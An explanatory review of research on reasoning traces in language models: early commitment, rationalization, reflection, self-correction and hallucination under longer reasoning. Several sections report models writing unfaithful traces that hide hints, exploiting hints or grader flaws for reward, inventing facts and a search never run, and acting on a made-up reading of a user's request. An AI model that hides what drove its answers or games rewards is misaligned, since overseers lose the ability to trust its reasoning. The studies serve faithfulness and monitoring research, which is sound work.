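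The most common flaw was a final answer that conflicted with the reasoning before it. For example, when asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, the model wrote that murder does not prevent anyone from going to jail and probably causes it, then chose "go to jail". On CommonsenseQA, this flaw occurred on average 0.23 times per premature trace and 0.09 times per gradual one. Such conflicts would be expected if the answer was already fixed and the reasoning could not change it.

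Gai and colleagues report confidence figures for a less convincing example. It describes James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and asks which idea he might *not* like. The model wrote that James would probably favour "control model", and answered "manual". At every checkpoint, at least 92% of its immediate answers were already "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a wrong conclusion, but the answer is consistent with the sentence they quote, since the question asks for an idea James would not like. Some of the flaws in their counts may also be mistakes by the checker. With DeepSeek-R1 as the checker instead of o3-mini, the gap on CommonsenseQA was narrower, with flaws found in 30% of premature traces and 20.4% of gradual ones.

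### Early answers to easy questions

A model may also settle early because it can already answer the question correctly. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Like Gai and colleagues, they interrupted traces to ask for an answer. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations, and had another language model predict the answer from the text of the trace so far.

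On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest science questions in GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the text reader's accuracy over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into traces and follows their effects, likewise links the causal role of a trace to the difficulty of the task.

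Settling early on the exam questions did little harm. When Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. The model's expressions of doubt also at least partly reflected real uncertainty. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and changes of direction were less than half as frequent in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (0.020 per step) as in the others (0.045).

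Ease alone doesn't explain what Gai and colleagues found, because if most flat trajectories came from easy questions, premature traces should contain fewer flaws than gradual ones. However, their comparison on existing benchmarks shows only a correlation across traces for different questions. An ambiguous question, for instance, might lead a model both to choose by habit and to struggle to justify its choice.

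Most errors do not necessarily begin with an early commitment. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the trace and kept it to the end. In the rest, the model settled on its wrong answer later.

### Changing the decision before the reasoning

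Experiments that alter the model's early decision give stronger evidence that such decisions shape the text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small chat models on questions with two possible answers. They recorded each model's activations just before the reasoning began, averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's activation space.

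A new question's position along this direction predicted the model's final answer well, with discrimination above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is chance). It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most. On those problems, the models seem to have worked out more of the answer during the trace.

Cox and colleagues then added this direction to the activations while the model was writing, to push it towards the opposite answer. These pushes often changed the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in random directions. In one case, the model normally judged correctly whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. After a push towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

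Part of this effect may bypass the reasoning, because the researchers kept pushing the model while it wrote its final answer. Pushing also had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried. Models also don't always stick to an early answer. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time on a task about anachronisms, even though reasoning usually did little to improve accuracy on that task.

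Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether a model would use a software tool to handle a request. A probe could predict the model's decision before it had written any reasoning, with discrimination above 0.9 on both benchmarks. This is weak evidence by itself, since the probe may only detect whether the request matches an available tool. Stronger evidence came from pushing the models towards or away from using a tool, which changed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest settings. A push in an unrelated direction changed none.

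For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using a tool, it noted the same problem but speculated that the user might mean the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the traces before and after such pushes. In one test of Qwen3-4B, they agreed on 58 changed decisions, and classed 53 of those as inventing facts, default values or user intentions to support the new decision.

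In the same test, the strongest push towards using a tool changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. One possible reason for the difference is that Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push at every token, so a longer response received more of it. Nobody alters the activations in ordinary use, so these experiments don't show how often a model invents support for its own decisions.

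### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

Gai and colleagues tried to train models out of early commitment. They started from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning that strengthens responses scoring above the average for the same problem. For a response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of rewards

Gai and colleagues adjust this quantity, called the advantage, according to how confidence develops over the trace. They interrupt each trace at six points and record the share of immediate answers that are correct, *c*₀ to *c*₁₀₀, where the subscript gives the percentage of the trace that the model has written:

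adjusted advantage = *A*ᵢ − η × (0.5*c*₀ + 0.3*c*₂₀ + 0.1*c*₄₀ − 0.1*c*₆₀ − 0.3*c*₈₀ − 0.5*c*₁₀₀)

The constant η sets the strength of the adjustment. If the six shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the sum in brackets is −0.65, and the response gets a bonus of 0.65η. If all six are 0.9, the weights cancel and the response gets no bonus. The sum is also zero when the model never gives the right answer, so a sum near zero can mean either that the model was right from the start or that it was never right.

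The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 467, 55 and 524, for example, it can reach 936 by adding 467 and 524 and subtracting 55. Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on two four-number versions. On the harder one, ordinary GRPO reached 19.1% accuracy and the adjusted version reached 61.1%. The paper's appendix lists the ordinary result as about 30%, which would make the improvement smaller but still large. On the easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

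The adjustment discourages early commitment, but it also gives partial credit to wrong responses if the model would have answered correctly when interrupted late in the trace. To separate the two effects, Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to responses with correct final answers. Accuracy on the harder puzzles still rose by 24 percentage points, compared with 42 for the full method, so partial credit probably accounts for much of the difference.

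The reasoning also improved. On the harder puzzles, the share of traces with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Among traces with correct answers, it fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. The average of the bracketed sum fell from −0.018 to −0.298. Higher accuracy alone would lower that average, because traces that never reach the right answer score zero. Dividing by accuracy gives about −0.09 and −0.49, a rough correction that assumes every wrong trace scores zero. Confidence therefore seems to have built more gradually within the successful traces too.

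Results on competition mathematics are much less decisive. The number of AIME 2025 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 11 to 13 out of 30 (36.7% to 43.3%). On HMMT, another 30-problem competition, the model solved five instead of three, but Gai and colleagues had used HMMT results to choose which version of that model to test. On a larger set of 500 hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 32.2% to 35.1%. On science questions, three Qwen3 models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points.

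The method uses the same correct final answers as ordinary training and doesn't need human judgements of individual reasoning steps. Interrupting the traces takes extra computation, and Gai and colleagues set η separately for different tasks, from 0.01 on the harder Countdown puzzles to 1 for the smaller mathematics model.

### Why ordinary training can favour early commitment

Gai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning could teach a model to answer without reasoning first, even on hard problems, where guessing early rarely works. During training on Countdown, some versions of Qwen2.5-3B stopped reasoning and wrote only an equation. When told to explain its thinking, one such version solved 59 of 100 problems, and its traces contained 169 flaws. A version that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98, with two flaws.

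They attribute this to two factors, reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility. Utility is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence builds gradually. They estimate it by comparing the accuracy of a model trained to build confidence gradually with that of a model trained to commit early. Accessibility is how readily the model produces gradual traces early in training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears among the model's own attempts. If a problem is so hard that the model almost never works its way to an answer, training has few good examples to reward, however useful they would be.

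Comparisons between Countdown variants support both parts of this account. In two variants with three numbers, gradual reasoning was about equally useful, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the variant where such reasoning was more common at the start. In two variants with four numbers, gradual reasoning was similarly accessible, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the variant where gradual reasoning helped more.

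Two pairs of puzzles are weak evidence for a general theory, and the measure of accessibility has a weakness. Gai and colleagues derive accessibility from the same bracketed sum, which is near zero whenever a model can't find the right answer. Harder puzzles will therefore tend to look less accessible even if the model hasn't committed to an answer. This weakness affects the explanation for the training results on the harder puzzles, but not the results themselves.

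Premature confidence also increased with model size. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, larger ones committed early more often on chemistry questions, even before reinforcement learning and even when only correct answers were compared. Larger models may be more prone to rationalize, but they also know more chemistry, which could also explain the pattern. Boppana and colleagues found that probes could identify larger models' final answers earlier in the trace, and they suggest this is because larger models have more stored knowledge.

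### Traces that leave out what drove the answer

When a model justifies an answer it has already chosen, its reasoning trace may omit the real reason for the choice. Researchers call such a trace unfaithful. To test for this, they usually add a hint to the question, select cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes 2023 work in which Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, or worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a later case in which researchers traced a model's internal computation. Given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the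 answer was 4, the model worked backwards from the hint and wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Training with rewards for correct answers improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. A model that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

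Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged a suggestion from the user in 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

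Such percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The methods also agreed very little on individual cases involving user suggestions. Differences of a few points between models or studies therefore mean little.

Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions between answers to paired questions. A model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each trace can look reasonable alone, but at least one answer must be wrong, and the model may have a tendency to say "yes" that neither trace mentions.

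In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a hint's influence from the timing of the model's confidence, because a trace can hide that influence. In one test, they began each problem with a hint that gave the correct answer as the one a Stanford professor had in mind. They counted a trace as taking a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. In two other tests, they trained models on flawed tasks. In the mathematics version of one, the correct answer was disguised as the question's number. In the other, the program that graded answers also accepted any number divisible by 5.

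Shortcut traces tended to show high confidence early, while confidence rose more gradually in the others. Zhang and colleagues measured this by making the model begin its answer at each point in the trace and checking how concentrated its probabilities were. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the resulting score separated the two kinds of trace with a discrimination of 0.78 to 0.9 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 on code. Asking the model how confident it was proved unreliable and did worse than chance in several tests. The mathematics problems were all difficult for the model, so it is unclear how often the score would raise a false alarm on easy questions that the model answers honestly from the start.

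Gai and colleagues tested whether discouraging early commitment would increase how often traces mention hints. They added misleading hints to mathematics problems and searched the traces for explicit mentions. Compared with ordinary training, their adjusted training raised the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's traces that mentioned the hint from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems, and from 5.4% to 8.2% on a set of harder arithmetic word problems. These rates cover every problem with a hint, including those where the hint didn't affect the answer, so they aren't comparable with the rates that Chen and colleagues and Young report.

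## Why re-checking can strengthen a false claim

Reasoning models often return to an earlier claim in a trace to check or revise it, which researchers call reflection. In mathematics, a model can redo a calculation from the numbers in the question, but on a closed-book question it can only rely on its own recall again, and faulty recall may have produced the false claim in the first place. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, followed false claims through long traces to see how reflection affects them.

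### An audit of questions about internet standards

Lu and colleagues chose the Requests for Comments (RFCs), a numbered series of documents that define how the internet works, as a subject with clear limits and easily verified facts. Each RFC has a title, authors and a publication date, and some replace earlier RFCs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and answered each one five times. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the claims and reflections in the traces, under human supervision.

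One set of questions asked for details such as an RFC's author, its date or the RFC it replaced. The researchers kept 439 of these questions, on which at least four of the five answers were wrong and the answers were consistent with each other. They call these errors "seen but unlearned" because they assume the facts were in DeepSeek-R1's training data but the model didn't retain them.

Each question in a second set was about why a protocol works in a certain way and contained three planted false statements. The researchers kept 484 questions on which at least four of the five answers failed to correct the planted errors. For comparison, they used 500 "why" questions without planted errors, which the model answered correctly all five times, and 92 questions with planted errors on which all five answers corrected every error.

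For one recall question, the model had to name the document that RFC 3866 replaced. RFC 3866 is about language tags in LDAP, a protocol for looking up information in directories. The model wrote that it was about email headers and soon made up a full title to match. After expressing doubt several times, it wrote "Wait, let me check" and described the top result of a web search it had never run, including an author, a company and a date. The made-up result had the same title, which the model treated as confirmation. It answered that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing, which is wrong.

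One of the planted-error questions asked why certain network nodes must validate a checksum to stop attackers forging an authentication code. The checksum detects damaged data, and the standard doesn't tie it to the authentication code. The model noticed that the code should be secure by itself, and at one point called its own explanation contradictory. It then imagined situations in which the checksum might matter, and concluded that the standard probably required the check.

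### A formula for changing confidence

Lu and colleagues describe reflection with a formula for how confidence changes between a claim's first appearance and the model's return to it:

change in confidence = α × feedback + (1 − α) × fit to the prompt

Feedback is how strongly the preceding reasoning step supports or opposes the claim. Fit to the prompt increases with the claim's similarity to the user's question, on the assumption that training to follow instructions teaches models to agree with what users write. The constant α sets the balance between the two. If α is 0.5, the last step counts slightly against a claim (−0.1), and the claim closely matches the question (+0.3), confidence rises by 0.1, even though the only evidence was unfavourable.

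The checksum example fits this account well, but the RFC 3866 example fits less well because the question implied that the document had replaced something and the model ended up denying it. Only the feedback term, in which one invention supports another, can explain that error.

Nobody has tested the formula. Lu and colleagues did not estimate α or either of the terms, and they acknowledge that they based their conclusions about confidence on reading traces, not on measuring confidence. Their closest measurement was an uncertainty score based on whether the model's likely alternative words would have changed a claim's meaning. Between the first third of the text and the rest, uncertainty fell by 13% on the recall questions and 16% on the planted-error questions, compared with 6% and 3% in their respective controls. When they split the text in half instead, uncertainty fell slightly more in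 the planted-error controls than on the planted-error questions. The score was also worse than chance at distinguishing hallucinated outputs from correct ones, so it is weak evidence about confidence.

### Reading the counts

Lu and colleagues report hallucination rates of 62.54% on recall questions and 56.08% on planted-error questions, and state that the model resisted false guidance in only 10.66% of cases. These figures are the shares of generated questions that they kept for each group (439 of 702, 484 of 863 and 92 of 863), so they depend on the selection rule. The 10.66% counts only questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly five times in a row, so it is not the share of answers in which the model resisted the errors. A model that corrected every planted error in 64% of its answers to each question would also get only about 10.7% of questions right all five times (0.64⁵). DeepSeek-R1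 did much worse than that, since it failed at least four times out of five on more than half of the planted-error questions.

The main evidence that reflection amplifies errors comes from counts of what the traces contain:

| Average per trace | Correct controls | Recall questions | Planted-error questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.77 | 52.66 | 38.67 |
| Reflections | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
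| Reflections per 100 claims | 12.0 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Hedging words ("perhaps", "maybe") | 16.92 | 37.14 | 25.67 |
| Hesitations ("but wait", "hold on") | 12.73 | 27.85 | 15.83 |
| Mentions of each key claim | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.06 |

Traces on the recall questions contain 2.1 times as many reflections as the controls, but they also contain more claims. Per claim, they contain about 1.5 times as many reflections. The paper reports "220% more" hedging, but 37.14 is 220% of 16.92, or 120% more.

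Even the smaller difference may have little to do with reflection causing errors. The recall questions ask for obscure details from 314 RFCs, while the controls ask for explanations based on 50, so question difficulty could explain both the hesitation and the mistakes. The selection rule also left few questions with both right and wrong traces to compare.

The 92 questions on which the model corrected every planted error are a closer comparison for the 484 on which it usually failed. The table of behaviour omits these 92, but Lu and colleagues report the length of their reasoning traces. Successful traces averaged 1,254 tokens and unsuccessful ones 1,173, so longer reasoning went with slightly better results on these questions.

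Repetition of key claims barely increased on the recall questions. It clearly increased on the planted-error questions, but that count could include the planted statements, which a model may repeat just by restating the question.

In the unsuccessful traces, the model corrected or rejected 74% of the false statements planted in the question, but it also produced an average of 5.25 false claims of its own and kept 2.94 of them, compared with 0.53 in the controls. From reading the traces, Lu and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes recognised a planted error and then invented facts that made the question seem reasonable. The counts are consistent with this, but they can't show why the model invented each claim.

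During reflection, the model also corrected or rejected 54% of the false claims it had introduced on the recall questions. It still answered wrongly, perhaps because rejecting a false claim doesn't help a model remember the true one.

### Inserting a correction

Correcting a false claim within a trace often fails to reverse the hallucination. Lu and colleagues took 40 hallucinated traces, found the first false statement in each, and inserted a correction before, at or after that point, written in the style of the model's own thinking. They then deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue from the correction. The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections but reversed the hallucination in only 22.5% of cases. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones.

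The gap between these figures is weaker evidence that models resist correction than it appears. A model that accepts the true title of RFC 3866 still has to recall which RFC it replaced. Reviewers also counted a hallucination as persisting if the new answer contained any factual error. In one of the paper's examples, the model dropped a false claim after the correction, but a different error remained.

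In addition, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller model derived from it, completed them. The smaller model probably contains less information about RFCs. Interpreting the 22.5% also requires knowing how often the smaller model reaches a correct answer from the same point without a correction.

### Detectors that rely on variation

Some hallucination detectors rely on agreement between repeated samples. One of them, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If ten answers split seven to three, the entropy is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If all ten agree, it is zero, even when the answer is false.

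Lu and colleagues found that some hallucinated traces had lower semantic entropy than correct ones, which they attribute to the model repeatedly returning to the same false claim. Methods that compare samples judged only 42.86% of the recall cases correctly, but this was a hard test because the researchers had selected those questions for consistent wrong answers.

Semantic entropy was nevertheless the best of the seven detectors tested, with a discrimination score of 0.85. SelfCheckGPT, which also compares samples, scored 0.71, and the other five, at 0.41 to 0.53, did little or no better than chance. Semantic entropy is slow to compute, though, and could take two hours for a text of 1,014 tokens.

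### Recovering from inserted errors

Other researchers have tested reflection by putting bad reasoning into a trace and seeing whether the model recovers. Two of these studies reach nearly opposite conclusions.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question. When asked directly, the models could usually tell that the first three were unhelpful. They were much worse at recovering when the same text appeared as their own thinking. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value.

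Short irrelevant openings disrupted larger models more, and the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these openings. In 29 of them, the model re-evaluated its work but checked details within the irrelevant line of reasoning, without detecting that it was solving the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution raised accuracy considerably, but at best to about half its normal level.

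von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that nine reasoning models nearly always recovered. They started with traces in which each model had solved a problem correctly, cut them at one of five points, and inserted a disturbance such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations each time and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five were correct. Most models were close to perfect on mathematics, science and logic. The strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in succession, with some reasoning of their own between them.

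The two experiments differ in how much they damage the trace. Yang and colleagues replaced the entire beginning, sometimes with a complete wrong solution and a final answer. von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and left the model's own correct work before it. They argue that the earlier set-up resembles an attack on the model more than an ordinary reasoning error. However, their own set-up is unusually favourable to the models. They used only problems that every model could already solve, and the wrong steps and made-up facts came from another model, which may make them easier to notice.

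Neither study covers the situation in the RFC audit, where the model lacks the right fact and writes the false one itself. In one trace that contained an invented rule about multiplying by nine, the model returned to the problem and set up the correct equation. But a question about RFC 3866 contains nothing from which the model could work out the correct title.

von Recum and colleagues also provide a reason to doubt that hedging is a sign of errors growing. Expressions of doubt became more common immediately after each disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences, and they were slightly more frequent in traces that recovered. When the researchers paraphrased the earlier reasoning in a more assertive style, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7 or 8%. Accuracy then fell more consistently than after any of the other changes, although the meaning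 was the same. The extra hesitation in Lu and colleagues' traces may therefore have been a sensible response to uncertainty that failed because the model did not know the answer.

### Overlooking its own mistakes

Sometimes a model does have the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, one model politely corrected them. When the same claim appeared as the model's own answer, it stopped there. The measure of this blind spot is

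blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own replies than for the same errors in users' messages. For example, a model with this gap that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only 28.4% of them in its own replies. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this gap, called the blind spot, by 89.3%, so the models could often correct an error once something prompted them to look for it.

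Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples almost never contain words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets of examples written by reasoning models, the median number of these words per example is 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

The effect is smaller for naturally occurring errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models detected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore usually isn't enough. The model may lack the information needed to answer correctly, or it may tend to accept the kinds of mistakes it makes, even when they are attributed to someone else.

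In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested whether models take back factual errors that their answers to other questions show they could recognize. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Three standard chat models took back at most 26% of such answers as they continued their responses.

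To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on the models' internal activations to separate true answers from false ones on other questions. For these wrong answers, the probe's output did not reliably show that they were false, but it predicted well whether the model would retract them. Yang and Jia interpret this output as a momentary belief that can contradict the model's knowledge. Pushing the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, and pushing them towards "correct" almost stopped retractions. A model may thus fail to correct a false claim because its activations just after writing the claim represent it as true. Yang and Jia did not test reasoning models, which retract answers much more often.

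### How often reflection changes an answer

In ordinary reasoning traces, most reflection leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

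The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is because it includes reflections on answers that were already right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and reflection raises this to 83%, the gain is equivalent to repairing 15% of its wrong answers. Kang and colleagues saved 24.5% of tokens by cutting reflection short, but lost up to 2.9% in accuracy.

In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report more harm from trying a second solution after a model finishes its first. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond and excluded cases in which both the first solution and the later ones were right. In the remaining cases, later solutions turned a right answer wrong 13% to 21.2% of the time and corrected a wrong one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time. The exclusion makes the harm look more common than it is across all problems. Kang and colleagues' comparison of first and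 final answers is a better guide to the overall effect, which was a small benefit in their tests.

Jiang and colleagues also told Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its trace. During the first solution, it corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were what they call fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake, and in another 31.1% it refused to change anything. These results resemble the RFC experiment, where models accepted many corrections without reaching a correct answer, and may also explain why earlier corrections worked better there. When Jiang and colleagues traced errors to their origins, correcting the original mistake slowed the appearance of new ones, but correcting only its consequences did not.

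### When a second look helps

Re-checking is more useful when the model is uncertain. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million traces from small models they had trained with reinforcement learning. The models changed strategy partway through only about 6.31% of traces, and accuracy was generally lower when they did. But when the researchers asked models to reconsider answers the models had generated with high uncertainty, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 8.41 percentage points. Some of that gain may come simply from a second attempt.

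*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. For questions of medium difficulty, prompting a model to reflect helped when most of its candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right. This is partly arithmetic, because the more answers are already right, the fewer reflection can fix and the more it can spoil. Even so, telling a model to double-check every answer will spoil some correct ones. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) likewise reports that reflection sometimes fixed a mistake and sometimes preserved it or added another.

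Whether re-checking helps also depends on the type of error. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the older GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its mistakes over three rounds of reflection, while a stronger DeepSeek model stopped improving after correcting 20%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from setting up the problem wrongly, which a model can't detect just by repeating the calculation.

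Training can make reflection more effective. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful critiques, then rewards reflections that improve the reasoning. The method increased accuracy and the quality of corrections. However, models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little, and a trained model may sometimes try to fix steps that were already right. The method also needs known correct answers to decide which critiques to keep, so it is harder to use on subjects where few questions have them.

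## Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

When a model can't recall a fact, re-checking won't supply it, so its best option is to abstain. How much the model reasons affects how often it abstains. The main evidence is Zhao and colleagues' comparison of 14 models, which is also the source of the Mylopoulos example.

### Fourteen models on closed-book questions

Zhao and colleagues tested models on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and the 824 in FRAMES. FACTS Parametric reflects what people commonly look up, such as "highest hockey stadium in india", while many FRAMES questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year that Picasso died. To make the models reason longer, the researchers raised the effort level, raised the token limit or appended "Wait" up to 12 times, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini graded each response as correct,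 incorrect or not attempted, and it disagreed with human graders on only 2 of 300 sampled cases.

Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. The Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six percentage points on SimpleQA when the token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, largely because the lower limit had cut off their reasoning. Raising the limit to 2,048 brought no further gain.

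Hallucination rates changed more, and in both directions. On SimpleQA, going from low to high reasoning effort raised the rate by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 12 for o3-mini. Longer reasoning lowered the rate by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, though R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still hallucinated more than some smaller open models. Several other models showed no consistent trend.

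The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than any change in reasoning budget. When the researchers tried dropping the usual instruction to answer only when sure, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from about 30% to more than 90%. They also dropped the instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, because it made them decline more than 80% of the questions, so rates for different models aren't always comparable.

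### Answer rate and error rate

A hallucination rate combines how often a model answers with how often its answers are wrong:

hallucination rate = answer rate × error rate among answers

In an invented example, a model at low effort answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 70% of those wrong, so its hallucination rate is 28% of all questions. At high effort, it answers 80 and gets 80% of those wrong, which raises the rate to 64%, though the number of right answers also rises from 12 to 16. If it had still gotten only 70% of its answers wrong, the rate would have doubled to 56%, so most of the increase comes from answering more often.

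The same calculation works on real figures. Zhao and colleagues ran six models on SimpleQA with reasoning off (or, for the GPT-5 models, at the minimal setting) and then with a small amount of reasoning. Dividing each hallucination rate by the share of questions answered gives the error rates here:

| | Answer rate, off → on | Error rate among answers, off → on | Hallucination rate, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
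| GPT-5 | 44.6% → 56.3% | 55% → 26% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% → 62.7% | 85% → 65% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% → 70.5% | 70% → 68% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.5% → 72.2% | 62% → 64% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% → 33.3% | 95% → 90% | 77.1% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% → 36.5% | 92% → 91% | 48.6% → 33.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's hallucination rate rose by 19 points even though its answers became slightly more reliable, so the whole increase came from answering more questions. Qwen3-8B's rate fell by 47 points mostly because it answered fewer questions, and it got no more right than before. GPT-5 is the clearest case of better recall, because it answered more questions and a much larger share of its answers were right.

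To find out what changed as reasoning grew longer, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions on which a model hallucinated at one setting but not the other. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong only with longer reasoning, it had declined to answer 95% at low effort and had answered the other 5% correctly. On the other two question sets, it had declined more than 85%. The models that hallucinated less with longer reasoning improved mainly by abstaining. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it declined 93.1% and answered 6.9% correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 88.8%.

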